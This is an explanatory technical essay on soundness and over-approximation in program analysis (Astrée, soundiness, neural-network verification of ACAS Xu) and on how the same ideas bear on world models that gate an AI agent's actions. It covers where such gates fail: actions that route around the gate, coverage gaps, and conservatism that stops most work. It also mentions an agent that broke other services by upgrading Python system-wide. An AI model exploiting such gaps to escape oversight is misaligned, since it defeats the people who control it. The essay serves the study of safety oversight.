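# Sound over-approximation as a design principle for AI world models used in oversight

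## Soundness, over-approximation and world models that gate actions

Static program analysis works out what a program can do from its text, without running it. Engineers use it on software whose failure would be very expensive or deadly, such as flight control. An analysis is sound if it accounts for every behaviour the program can have. A sound analysis usually also allows for behaviours that never occur, so it sometimes warns of faults that do not exist. Deliberately predicting too much in this way is called over-approximation.

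Soundness, in the program analyst's sense, may also be useful for screening an AI system's actions. Some developers now use a predictive model, called a world model, to forecast what each proposed action would lead to, and a gate refuses the action if the forecast looks bad. If the world model were sound, its forecast would include every outcome that could follow, so a missing outcome would never be the reason the gate allowed a harmful action. Whether learned models can meet that standard is an open question, and so is how many harmless actions the gate would refuse.

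### Soundness, completeness and precision

In *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, Xie, Naik and colleagues trace the term "sound" to deductive logic, where a system is sound if it proves only valid arguments. They call a bug detector sound if it can detect every error of a certain class. The two definitions agree, although they look like opposites, when the detector's verdict is "this program has no such error", because a detector that catches every error returns that verdict only when it is true.

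Patrick Cousot's *Avionic Software Verification by Abstract Interpretation* (2007) considers an analyser that answers yes or no when asked whether a program meets its specification. The analyser is sound if its answers are right, and complete if it answers yes whenever the program does meet the specification. Sound analysers range from useless to complete, and their position on this scale is called precision, the degree to which an analysis avoids predicting behaviours that never occur.

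No automatic analysis can be both sound and free of false alarms for every program. A program may run forever and may meet infinitely many combinations of inputs, and no algorithm can decide for every program even whether it eventually stops. Cousot notes in *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* that a sound abstraction without false alarms exists mathematically, but that no computer can calculate it. We therefore have to choose between two kinds of error. Testing examines only some of the possible executions and can miss a bad one, while a sound analysis examines a superset of them and can raise an alarm over an execution that cannot happen.

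Physical systems pose a different obstacle with the same effect. Instruments measure the initial state of a tank, a car or an aircraft only roughly, and disturbances affect it afterwards. Simulating even a million trajectories leaves infinitely many between them unchecked.

### When an abstraction is sound

An abstraction is a simpler model in which each abstract state stands for many real states. Write N(s) for the set of states that the real system can enter next from state s. Write α(s) for the abstract state that stands for s, and M(a) for the set of abstract states that the model allows after a. The abstraction is sound if

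for every real state s, and every t in N(s), α(t) is in M(α(s)).

The model must allow, from each abstract state a, every step the real system can take from any real state that a represents. M(a) may also contain successors that have no real counterpart. In *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues build the tightest M that meets this condition. Their model has a step from a to b exactly when at least one real state represented by a can step to a real state represented by b.

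Safety in the model now carries over to the real system. An abstract state counts as unsafe if any real state behind it is unsafe, and the model's starting states must cover every real starting state. For any real run s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the model can start in α(s₀) and, by the condition, move to α(s₁), then to α(s₂), and so on for as long as the run lasts. Every real run therefore has a matching run in the model. If a real run reached an unsafe state, its match would reach an unsafe abstract state. So if a search of the model finds no path to an unsafe abstract state, the real system has no path to an unsafe state. Clarke and colleagues prove this for a family of specifications about all possible runs.

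The converse fails, as their example of a traffic light shows. The real light goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The abstraction keeps red and merges green and yellow into a single state, "go". Since green leads to yellow, the model must allow a step from "go" to "go", and that step can repeat forever. The claim "the light always turns red again" is therefore true of the real light but false in the model. An alarm in the model may be false, so somebody has to check whether it corresponds to a run of the real system.

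Every question about a three-state light is decidable, so the false alarm here comes only from the detail lost by merging green and yellow into "go". *Local Completeness in Abstract Interpretation* notes that undecidability is only part of the reason for false alarms in general, and describes completeness as extremely rare in practice. The remedy is to refine the model. Clarke and colleagues use a program that finds the shortest initial part of the alarm-raising run that no real run can follow, splits the last abstract state in it, and checks again. Splitting "go" back into green and yellow removes the alarm, and the model stays sound throughout. On a Fujitsu chip design of about 500 latches, too large for the checkers they had tried before, three such refinements led them to a real and subtle error.

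### A tank

A tank holds an unknown amount between 40 and 60 litres. Each pumping step adds between 5 and 8 litres, and the tank must never hold more than 80. The abstract states are intervals, and soundness requires the interval for each step to contain every level the tank can reach at that step. Adding the lower ends together and the upper ends together gives an interval that meets this requirement.

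| After step | Interval (litres) | Gate with a limit of 80 | Point forecast (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 40–60 | | 50 |
| 1 | 45–68 | allows | 56.5 |
| 2 | 50–76 | allows | 63 |
| 3 | 55–84 | refuses | 69.5 |

The last column starts from the middle of the range and adds the average inflow of 6.5 litres at each step. It ends at 69.5 litres, well under the limit, so a gate that relied on it would allow the third step. That figure is fine as a best guess, but a tank that started at 60 litres and took in 8 litres at each of the three steps would hold 84.

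The refusal in this example is justified because the level can reach 84 litres. Suppose instead that the pump overheats and cannot deliver more than 19 litres over any three steps. The highest possible level is then 79 litres, so the third step is always safe. The model is still sound because its intervals contain every possible level, but it treats the steps as unrelated and still predicts that the level could reach 84 litres, which is now a false alarm. Avoiding it requires an abstraction that records relations between quantities, like those used by analysers for flight software.

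### What a learned world model predicts

The two ranges for the tank form a small, handwritten world model. A learned world model gets its account of cause and effect from data. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form, in which the model compresses the history of observations and actions into an internal state. It then uses that state and a candidate action to produce a probability distribution over what comes next, which may include a safety cost. An AI system can plan with such a model or practise inside it, and a gate can use it to decide whether to allow an action.

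Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, built a gate of this kind for agents that operate a computer. The world model is a large language model. It receives the state of the screen, the proposed action, the task and a list of safety policies. It then describes in words what the action would do immediately and how it might affect the task later, and lists the policies those effects would violate. A fixed rule turns this list into a risk score, and only actions at or below a threshold may run. If no candidate passes, the agent gets an explanation and tries again. One case they observed shows why predicting later effects matters. An agent trying to get a project running upgraded Python for the whole machine, which looked harmless but broke other services that depended on the old version.

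Nothing in this arrangement makes the prediction an over-approximation. Developers typically train a world model to predict the next state, which favours forecasts that are close on average over the data. In the tank example, suppose the starting level is uniformly distributed between 40 and 60 litres, and the inflow at each step is independent and uniformly distributed between 5 and 8 litres. Three steps then take the tank past 80 litres about 2 per cent of the time. A model that always predicts "no overflow" is right about 98 per cent of the time but misses every overflow.

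In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to predict whether actions in recorded agent runs were risky. Models with fairly high accuracy often had weak recall, the share of truly risky actions that a model flags. For several models, recall fell sharply when they had to assess a later action instead of the current one, while accuracy barely changed.

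A distribution over outcomes is closer to what a gate needs than a single forecast, but it also comes from the data and can put almost no weight on an outcome that the data lacked. Some architectures leave out information by design. Wang and colleagues point to models that learn only what helps to predict reward, in which two situations can look identical even though one hides a hazard. They also warn that a planner searching for good actions tends to favour those whose results the model predicts too optimistically, so the errors occur where they do the most damage. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learning a predictive model together with a symbolic abstraction that a verifier can analyse, which implies that prediction alone does not supply such an abstraction.

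### Four premises

Even when a gate computes with a sound abstraction, its guarantee depends on four premises: the model covers the real world's behavior, the safety specification captures the harm, no action bypasses the gate, and a safe fallback exists when the gate refuses an action. The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, which pairs a world model with a safety specification and a verifier, depends on all four.

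Coverage is the hardest premise for a learned model to meet. Suppose a worn valve passes 11 litres a step, but the model assumes at most 8. If the tank starts at 60 litres, the model's upper bound after two steps is 76, so the gate allows the second step and the tank ends up holding 82. The error is in the assumed flow rate, not the arithmetic. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of some 150 ways to check robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that formal methods can give strong guarantees, but only where the criteria, the state estimates and the assumptions about dynamics match the task.

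A specification can fail even when the world model is perfect. For example, "at most 80 litres" doesn't specify the liquid. In SafePred, a language model extracts the policies from written safety documents, so the check is unlikely to cover a harm that the documents don't mention.

The third premise fails in the tank example if a second hose bypasses the gate, and software agents have many such routes. The guard in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues checks only actions that the configuration marks as eligible, and all other actions run under the environment's ordinary rules. Wang and colleagues say that a gate can bound behaviour only as far as it has the authority to intervene.

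A gate also has to account for what happens after it refuses an action. Switching off a pump is usually harmless, but a car at speed cannot be safely switched off. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action can violate no constraint now yet lead to states from which disaster is unavoidable. In the tank example, if the valve needs one more step to close, water keeps running in after a refusal. Refusing the third step at 76 litres still ends at 84, so the gate has to refuse the second step, when the worst case after closing is 76. In general, before allowing an action, the gate must check that a backup policy, some simple behaviour such as braking, would still work afterwards.

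### Sound with respect to what?

The coverage premise distinguishes two kinds of soundness. An analysis is sound relative to a model if it covers everything the model permits, and sound relative to the world if it covers everything the real system can do. A proof can establish soundness relative to the model, but soundness relative to the world also requires evidence that the model fits, such as measurements of the pump or a runtime monitor that compares observed inflows with the assumed 5 to 8 litres. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, observes that assumptions and uncertainty bounds of this sort often lie entirely outside a learned world model, which leaves a monitor with little to compare observations against.

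Program analysis tools are often not fully sound, even though they have the program's text to work from. Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues wrote in *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015) that they knew of no realistic whole-program analysis tool that did not deliberately leave out some behaviours. For example, JavaScript has a command, eval, that runs a piece of text as code. Accounting for everything that code might do would overwhelm the analysis, so tools commonly assume eval does nothing unless they can work out the text in advance. Few large JavaScript programs avoid eval, so a guarantee that is "sound except for eval" covers few programs in practice. Livshits and colleagues coined the word "soundy" for such tools and asked fellow researchers to state the exclusions openly. A world model needs a similar list of exclusions, but the list is much harder to write for a learned model because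 nobody chose what its training data would leave out.

A statistical guarantee is a bound that holds with a stated probability over sampled data, whereas a sound analysis gives a bound that holds for every case the model allows. Conformal prediction, for instance, measures a predictor's errors on held-out data and widens its later predictions to match. For the tank, the guarantee would be that three steps stay within the limit with probability 98 per cent. That is true under the spread assumed above, but the chance of at least one overflow in a hundred independent fillings is still 86 per cent. The guarantee also depends on where the samples came from. If operators start from a full 60 litres every time, the chance of overflow on a single filling rises from 2 per cent to about 38, while the sound interval of 55 to 84 still holds.

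Neither kind of guarantee is stronger in every respect. Samples come from the real tank, so the statistics reflect any valve wear already present during sampling, while the proof still assumes 8 litres. But the statistical guarantee is harder to apply to a gate on an AI system, because the system chooses its own actions and has no reason to choose them in the same proportions as the data.

### Conservatism

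Soundness alone is easy to achieve. If M(a) contains every abstract state, so that any state may follow any other, the soundness condition holds for every system. A gate built on that model blocks every action for which harm is conceivable, and so permits nothing. This rules out harmful actions, but it doesn't prevent harm when inaction is dangerous.

A useful sound gate is less conservative than this one, meaning that it refuses a smaller share of safe actions. Under the even spread assumed earlier, about 98 per cent of third steps leave the tank within its limit, and the interval gate refuses all of them, so its conservatism at that step is 100 per cent. If a gauge reads the starting level exactly, the gate can allow the third step whenever the tank began at 56 litres or less, since 56 and 24 make 80. It then refuses only the fullest fifth of tanks, and conservatism drops to about 18 per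 cent with no loss of soundness. The gauge would not correct an error in the gate's assumed inflow.

A safety score alone doesn't show how much a gate reduces task completion. Zhao and colleagues ran one agent on office-style computer tasks and scored its adherence to safety boundaries and its task completion, each out of 100. Without a predictive gate, the agent scored 76.8 for adherence and 83.6 for completion. With the gate, it scored 85.1 and 82.4, a fair trade. Then they reversed the predictions, so that the gate blocked actions the world model predicted were safe and allowed those it predicted were risky. Adherence rose to 90.1, the best result in that comparison, and completion fell to 13.7. Adherence most likely rose because an agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule.

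How much conservatism is tolerable depends on how much harm a missed error could do. Xie and colleagues weighed missed errors against computing time and the time users waste on false alarms, and they expected people to adopt sound tools mainly where a single missed error could be catastrophic.

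## Airbus flight software and the Astrée analyser

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, and software calculates how far to move the control surfaces. A division by zero could halt that software in flight. In November 2003, an analyser named Astrée proved that no error of this kind could occur in the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340. The program had 132,000 lines of C, and the analysis took 1 hour 20 minutes on a PC, according to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*. Researchers at that university, in Paris, had begun writing Astrée two years earlier. They based it on abstract interpretation, a method that Patrick and Radhia Cousot set out in 1977.

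### How abstract interpretation works

An ordinary interpreter runs a program by keeping one value for each variable and updating the values statement by statement. An abstract interpreter goes through the same statements but keeps a description of many possible values. The abstract domain determines what this description can express. In the interval domain, which the tank example used, the description is a lower and an upper bound for each variable.

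The analyser needs an abstract version of every kind of statement. Adding 1 to a variable moves both ends of its interval up by 1. A test such as x < 10 removes the part of the interval that fails it. Where the program branches, the analyser follows both paths and then takes the smallest interval that contains both results.

Write γ(A) for the set of real states that a description A stands for, S(X) for the states that statement S can produce from the states in X, and S♯(A) for the description that the analyser computes. The abstract counterpart of S is sound if, for every A,

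S(γ(A)) ⊆ γ(S♯(A)).

This is the condition the traffic-light model had to meet, applied to one statement at a time. Miné and Delmas (2015) point out in *Towards an Industrial Use of Sound Static Analysis* that programs combine a small set of basic operations. If the designers get each operation right once, the analysis is sound for every program that combines them.

Loops are the hard part because they may repeat any number of times. Suppose a controller makes ten pumping steps and reads a setting for each from a table called slot, whose ten entries are numbered 0 to 9.

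```
done = 0
left = 10
while done < 10:
    done = done + 1
    left = left - 1
    read slot[left]
```

This program reads entries 9 down to 0 and never reads outside the table. The analyser has to find intervals that contain the variables' values every time the program reaches the top of the loop. It begins with the starting values, applies the loop body to them, merges the result with the starting values, and repeats.

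| Round | done, at the top of the loop | left, at the top of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 9 to 10 |
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 8 to 10 |
| 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| 11 | 0 to 10 | −1 to 10 |
| 12 | 0 to 10 | −2 to 10 |

When a round leaves every interval unchanged, the analyser has reached a fixed point. The intervals then hold for any number of repetitions, because they contain the starting values and running the loop body again cannot produce a value outside them. The interval for `done` settles at 0 to 10, because the loop test removes the value 10 before the next addition. No test involves `left`, so the lower end of its interval drops by one every round and the computation never finishes.

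Widening forces the analysis to finish. When a bound is still moving, the analyser pushes it outward, in the simplest version all the way to infinity. After the first round, this gives "0 or more" for done and "10 or less" for left, and the next round confirms that both descriptions hold. One more pass without widening brings done back to 0 to 10, but left still has no lower bound. The final result is sound, but it contains a false alarm because the intervals don't rule out the program reading slot[−3].

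The octagon domain removes the alarm because it relates variables to each other. It records limits on the sums and differences of pairs of variables, in the form ±x ± y ≤ c. At the start, done and left add up to 10. Each trip through the loop adds 1 to done and subtracts 1 from left, so their sum is still 10 when the program reads the table. At that point done is between 1 and 10, so left is between 0 and 9. The extra precision takes more computing time, which grows with the cube of the number of variables.

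### From 1,200 false alarms to none

In *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (2007, first presented in June 2003), Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues describe how they made Astrée precise enough for flight software. Their main target program had 132,000 lines and about 10,000 global variables. Their initial analyser, which relied mostly on intervals, raised 1,200 false alarms on it. The refined version raised 11, and 3 on some versions of the program. They needed so few because someone has to examine each alarm by hand. They estimated that at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, checking the alarms for a program of a few hundred thousand lines would take several person-years.

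Astrée's developers refined the analyser on a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could attribute its alarms to the analyser's imprecision. They traced a false alarm back to the point where the analyser had lost information and fixed the problem there. Sometimes the abstract domain could already express the missing fact, and they only had to make an operation more precise. Otherwise they had to design a new domain. One repair typically removed dozens or even hundreds of alarms.

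Octagons over all the variables would have taken far too much computation, so the analyser built about 2,600 small ones, with an average of four variables each. Only 400 of them improved the result. The analyser also used decision trees to handle true-or-false variables. Flight programs often store whether X is zero in a variable B, then later divide by X if B is false. Separate intervals for B and X don't record this connection, but a decision tree does, by keeping one interval for X when B is true and another when B is false. Simple algebra removed some alarms. If X lies between 0 and 1, computing X − 0.2X piece by piece gives a range of −0.2 to 1, because the analyser treats the two occurrences of X as unrelated. Rewriting the expression as 0.8X first gives the correct range, 0 to 0.8.

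Digital filters, which smooth sensor signals, required new mathematics. Each new output of such a filter is aX − bY + t, where X is the last output, Y the one before it, and t comes from the input. Take a = 1.5 and b = 0.7, as in a sample filter that École Normale Supérieure gives. If all the analyser has is that X and Y both lie between −M and M, the next output could be as large as 2.2M plus the input. The interval more than doubles in each round, and widening sends it to infinity. Real outputs stay bounded because X and Y move together. Blanchet and colleagues proved that, when 0 < b < 1 and a² < 4b, the constraint

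X² − aXY + bY² ≤ k

survives every step of the filter, provided k is at least (T/(1 − √b))², where T is the largest possible size of t. The constraint describes an ellipse, and a domain of ellipses lets Astrée confine the sample filter's output to between −1327.05 and 1327.05. Automatic refinement of the kind that split the traffic light's "go" state would have struggled here. Blanchet and colleagues regarded the invention of such domains as purely intellectual work that nobody had yet automated.

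By November 2003, Astrée no longer raised any alarms on the A340 software, so it was sound on that program without producing false alarms. Airbus applied an extended version to the A380's flight control code at the end of 2004, a few months before the aircraft's first flight.

Two Airbus engineers, Delmas and Souyris, repeated the exercise on another control program of about 200,000 lines. They report in *Astrée* that the first run produced 467 alarms. The analyser was widening too often in one frequently used piece of code, which inflated the intervals of its variables, by a factor of 200 in one place. The analyser's developers added an option to widen half as often, and 327 alarms remained. Many of these came from a function that divides by the difference between neighbouring entries in a table. The difference is never zero, but the analyser was mixing up the possible row numbers. The engineers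 inserted an instruction to analyse each row number separately, and the count fell to 11.

One of the 11 alarms was real. The program checked that the values in two hardware registers were large enough, then read the registers again and divided by their sum. Hardware can change a register between two reads, so the sum could be zero. Delmas and Souyris eventually reduced the number of alarms to zero on this program too.

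### What the proof rests on

Astrée checks for a narrow class of faults, such as division by zero, numerical overflow and access outside an array, so a program that moved the rudder the wrong way could pass. Limiting the analysis to these faults meant that nobody had to write a specification, because the analyser can extract the checks from the source code.

The programs were also unusually regular. A generator had produced much of the code from control engineers' block diagrams, and every program repeated the same cycle of reading inputs, computing, writing outputs and waiting for the clock. The programs never allocated memory while running, and no function called itself. If Astrée encounters a construct it does not support, it rejects the program with an error message.

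The analysis needs some information that the program doesn't contain. Delmas and Souyris had to supply a range for every hardware input and a maximum number of clock ticks, 3,600,000. For the sine function, they supplied only the fact that its result lies between −1 and 1, an over-approximation that anyone can check. The input ranges are less reliable, because a broken sensor can violate them, just as the worn valve violated the tank's assumed inflow. Astrée also analyses C source code, whereas the aircraft runs machine code, so a faulty compiler could reintroduce an error. Airbus has experimented with CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof that it preserves a program's meaning.

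An alarm that nobody investigates also leaves a gap in the analysis. After a write that might fall outside an array, Astrée continues only with the cases in which the write was in bounds. An out-of-bounds write could set another variable to zero and cause a division by zero later, and Astrée would raise no alarm at the division. Delmas and Souyris therefore insisted on resolving every alarm.

### Programs with several threads

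Flight control programs run their steps in a fixed order. Cockpit display software usually has several threads, which the operating system interrupts and resumes, so the order of steps differs between runs. A sound analysis has to cover every possible order, and there are too many to list.

AstréeA, an extension of Astrée, first analyses each thread as if it ran alone and records the values that thread may write to shared variables. It then analyses every thread again, taking into account the other threads' writes. It repeats this step until no new values appear, which is another fixed point. The analysis then covers every order in which the threads can run.

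Miné and Delmas applied AstréeA to a cockpit application with 15 threads and 2.1 million lines. Early experiments produced more than 12,000 alarms, which specialising the analyser reduced to 1,095. This left 99.94 per cent of the lines free of alarms, but it is not a proof until someone has dealt with the remaining alarms. Airbus engineers then tried AstréeA on two versions of a similar application for a different aircraft, which shared about a fifth of its hand-written code with the first. They got 8,573 and 10,735 alarms, and the analysis ran about six times slower. The analyser was still sound on the new program without further work, but it was less precise.

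Part of the analyser's precision came from extra assumptions. Miné explains in *AstréeA* that the analyser can take advantage of a scheduler that uses a single processor core and always runs the highest-priority thread. The applications rely on this scheduler to work correctly, so the assumption is reasonable on current aircraft, but it would be false on a computer with several cores.

### Where analysts gave soundness up

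Ordinary software is full of features that Airbus's coding rules forbid. Besides eval, the manifesto *In Defense of Soundiness* lists several that analysers commonly ignore. Reflection lets a Java program choose a method by name as it runs, and then call it. A sound analyser could assume that such a call might reach any method, but the results would be too imprecise to use, and often slow to compute because the analysis would have to track huge sets of possibilities. Most tools therefore skip reflective calls, which can leave much of the program unanalysed. They also tend to skip native code, which is compiled code in another language that a Java program calls and that may change its data. Users of code editors and bug finders can tolerate these omissions.

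Astrée accepts only part of the C language, so its soundness does not contradict the manifesto's claim that no realistic whole-program tool is fully sound. A soundy tool accepts the whole language but treats some features that are hard to analyse as if they did nothing. The same choice arises when an AI system proposes an action that the world model does not cover. The gate can refuse the action, which makes it more conservative, or ignore the gap and risk missing a harm.

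The manifesto also urged researchers to compare unsound analyses with what programs do when they run. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (Samhi, Just and colleagues, 2024) did this with 13 tools and 1,000 Android apps. The researchers extracted each tool's call graph, a map of which methods in an app can call which others. They added a logging command to every method and fed each app random inputs for five minutes. If a method appeared in the log but not in a tool's call graph, the tool had definitely missed it. On average, the tools missed 61 per cent of the methods that ran. The random inputs reached only 8 per cent of an app's methods on average, so the tools probably miss many more.

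The main cause is that Android itself calls some of an app's methods. For example, an app may hand Android a background task, and Android later calls the app's method for carrying it out. No line in the app makes that call, so a tool that does not model Android's part treats the method as dead code, along with everything that only this method calls. Of the omissions that Samhi and colleagues found, a fifth were methods that Android calls directly, and the rest were methods further down the call chain. An earlier project's systematic list of such directly called methods hardly helped, because it contained only 379 of the 1.08 million methods that ran. Malware authors can exploit this gap. The Scylla malware family starts its harmful code through Android's job scheduler, and only 4 of the 13 tools could trace a path to the trigger.

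Greater precision made the omissions worse. In theory, a more precise algorithm for building a call graph removes only calls that cannot happen. Samhi and colleagues compared several standard algorithms on the 126 apps that every tool could process, which were probably among the simplest. In FlowDroid, a tool for finding data leaks, the least precise algorithm missed an average of 1,294 executed methods per app, and the most precise missed 1,965. Samhi and colleagues could not tell whether the algorithms or their implementations caused this. One plausible explanation is that a precise algorithm discards a call when it finds no object for the call to act on. If Android creates that object without the tool detecting it, the algorithm discards a real call.

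Astrée's designers removed more than a thousand false alarms without excluding real program behaviours, because they could check each new abstract domain against the rules of C. Developers who narrow a learned world model's forecasts have no such rules, so they may exclude real outcomes along with impossible ones.

### The need for a written semantics

In the condition S(γ(A)) ⊆ γ(S♯(A)), the analyser computes the right-hand side. The left-hand side is what the statement can really do, and a proof needs an independent account of it. DO-333, the formal methods supplement to the aviation industry's software standard, accepts formal methods for source code provided the code has a well-defined formal semantics, a mathematical account of what each statement can do. For C, that account begins with a standard written in English, which leaves some points open. Miné and Delmas describe a semantics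 that allows every reading of an ambiguous rule, so that one analysis covers them all.

Miné and Delmas's work on cockpit software extends the approach slightly beyond the program. The applications call an operating system whose behaviour is defined by a published specification, ARINC 653. Miné and Delmas wrote simplified versions of 66 of its functions, in 3,900 lines of C, and treated any message from another application as arbitrary data. The analysis is sound only if these simplified versions include everything the real operating system can do. The main reason to trust them is that they are short enough for engineers to read and check.

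Nobody has written such a specification for a kitchen or a motorway, and the documentation of the software tools that AI agents call rarely covers everything those tools can do. A learned world model has only recorded data instead of a specification. Checking a model against recordings can reveal omissions, as the five-minute runs did for the Android call graphs, but no finite set of recordings can prove that the model has none.

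The learned model itself does have an exact semantics. A neural network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, so an analyser can pass intervals through its layers and bound every output. If the network steers an aircraft, those outputs are the commands whose safety is in question, but if it predicts the world, the analysis bounds only the model's predictions, and what actually happens may fall outside them.

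## The ACAS Xu neural controller for aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close, the system advises a turn. Its designers calculated the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a very large table. Researchers then trained neural networks that imitate the table and are 1000 times smaller. These networks are an early research prototype and have become a standard test for methods that verify neural controllers.

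*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes the system, which has seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The last two inputs select one of 45 networks, which takes the other five as its inputs. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. It scores five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The advisories are to do nothing, or to turn left or right at either 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

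### Properties of the network alone

Each of the 300 neurons computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a function called ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we fix which neurons output zero, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of which neurons output zero. According to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), splitting the search into these cases quickly makes it grow exponentially.

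In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented a solver that delays the splitting as long as possible, and used it to check properties of the ACAS Xu networks. One property is that the network advises a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Checking all ten such properties on the relevant networks takes 186 separate checks. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. At an annual competition for network verifiers in 2026, three tools completed all 186 checks with a limit of 116 seconds each (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The property being checked held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

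All these properties concern a single run of one network. A network that advises a turn may still advise it too late, and a second later it may advise the opposite turn. Whether the aircraft collide depends on the closed loop, in which the network's advice changes the aircraft's path and the new position changes the network's next advice.

### Reachability step by step

To prove a closed loop safe, an analyser computes its reachable set, or a larger set that contains it:

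1. Start with a set of states, such as a range of positions and speeds.
2. Bound the network's outputs over that set, which gives every command the controller could issue.
3. Push the set through the equations of motion under those commands. The result must contain every state the system can be in at the next decision, and the analyser also needs to cover the states in between.
4. If the result touches an unsafe state, raise an alarm. Otherwise, repeat from step 2.

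Write π(x) for the controller's command in state x, and F(x, u) for the state that follows when the command is u. The sets X₀, X₁, X₂, … are sound if, for every k,

F(x, π(x)) is in Xₖ₊₁ for every x in Xₖ.

If some Xₖ₊₁ lies entirely inside Xₖ, the system can never leave Xₖ, and the guarantee holds for all time. This is the kind of fixed point that Astrée searches for in a program's loops. The equations of motion in this section are handwritten. If they also came from data, their errors would need a separate bound.

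The second step is the new difficulty, which a network with one ReLU neuron can illustrate. Its input x lies between −1 and 3, the neuron computes h = max(0, x), and the output is u = h − 0.5x. The output equals half the absolute value of x, so it lies between 0 and 1.5.

Interval arithmetic bounds h between 0 and 3 and −0.5x between −1.5 and 0.5, so their sum lies between −1.5 and 3.5. This range is sound, but it is more than three times as wide as the true range because the calculation treats h and x as unrelated.

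A linear relaxation keeps the relation by enclosing h between two straight lines in x. The upper line joins the neuron's values at the two ends of the input range, so h ≤ 0.75x + 0.75. The lower line can be ax for any slope a from 0 to 1, so h ≥ ax. Substituting the upper line gives u ≤ 0.25x + 0.75, which is at most 1.5. With a = 1, the lower line gives u ≥ 0.5x, which is at least −0.5. With a = 0.5, it gives u ≥ 0.

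| Method | Bounds on u |
|---|---|
| exact | 0 to 1.5 |
| intervals | −1.5 to 3.5 |
| linear relaxation, lower slope 1 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| linear relaxation, lower slope 0.5 | 0 to 1.5 |

In a deep network, the analyser substitutes such lines layer by layer, a technique called bound propagation. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, also searches for good slopes for the lines. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem. In the example, it could treat negative and positive x separately, and the relaxation would add no error because the ReLU is a straight line on each side. A neuron needs relaxing only if its sum can be either positive or negative over the current set, so smaller sets usually mean fewer relaxed neurons and tighter bounds.

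### Accumulated error

Suppose an aircraft is up to 100 metres to either side of its track, and each second the controller moves it back by half its offset. After ten seconds, the offset is at most 0.1 metres. Now suppose the analyser keeps only the range of corrections at each step, initially −50 to 50 metres, and not which correction belongs to which offset. It must then include the case where an aircraft 100 metres off track moves another 50 metres away. Its bound grows to 150 metres after one second, 225 after two and about 5,770 after ten, which is still sound but too loose to be useful.

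Expressing the correction as a formula in the offset solves this particular problem. But the relaxation of the ReLUs usually leaves some slack, and the next step starts from the enlarged set. If each step adds a new error of up to ε and multiplies the existing error by L, the total follows

eₖ₊₁ = L·eₖ + ε.

With ε = 5 metres and L = 0.5, the error never exceeds 10 metres. With L = 1.1, it is about 80 metres after ten steps and 5,800 after fifty.

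The same thing happened in a 2026 competition for closed loops, described in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026). One task was to keep a spacecraft within a speed limit for 40 seconds as it approached another. Simulated flights looked stable, but the reachable set that the tool CORA computed "explodes over time", and no tool solved the task as set. JuliaReach found a proof only after halving the range of starting speeds. Another task was to balance a pole on a cart, with a controller that acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds. CORA succeeded only after shrinking the starting range to 40 per cent of its width in every dimension. Because nothing in these tasks refuses individual actions, the effect of conservatism is that a controller that may well be safe gets no proof, or gets one for fewer starting states.

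Splitting the starting set keeps the errors smaller but takes more work. Halving each of d dimensions gives 2ᵈ pieces, each of which needs its own analysis. The table shows how many pieces the tools used in 2026 and how long the whole analysis took.

| Task | Tool | Pieces | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot navigation, controller trained for robustness | CROWN-Reach | 25 | 22 |
| Robot navigation, ordinary controller | CROWN-Reach | 640 | 135 |
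| Double pendulum | JuliaReach | 72 | 825 |
| Double pendulum | CROWN-Reach | 225 | 67 |
| Quadrotor | CROWN-Reach | 1,024 | 3,466 |

The number of pieces is only a rough guide to how long verification takes, because the tools use different methods. CORA proved the quadrotor safe in 33 seconds. Training made a larger difference on the navigation task, where CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller, trained on single points, and 2 seconds to verify a more robust one trained on sets of states.

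### Working backwards from collisions

An earlier project had proved safety for HorizontalCAS, a similar system with smaller networks. Its method can allow for sensor errors and pilot delay, but the analysis fixed the two aircraft's speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second. Even with fixed speeds, it took 227 hours of processor time and covered 74 million pieces.

Bak and Tran wanted to cover the full range of speeds, up to 1,200 feet per second for each aircraft. Their other assumptions all favoured the system. Both aircraft keep a constant speed, the intruder flies straight, the sensors are perfect, and the system's own aircraft follows each advisory immediately and exactly. Because these assumptions exclude the slow pilots, noisy sensors and turning intruders that a real system has to cope with, a collision would point to a fault in the advisories themselves.

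To avoid bounding the networks' outputs, they added a layer that rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before a network runs. Every state in a grid cell then produces the same input, so one run gives the exact advisory for the whole cell. With this layer, the controller behaves like a large lookup table, and the analysis works for any type of network.

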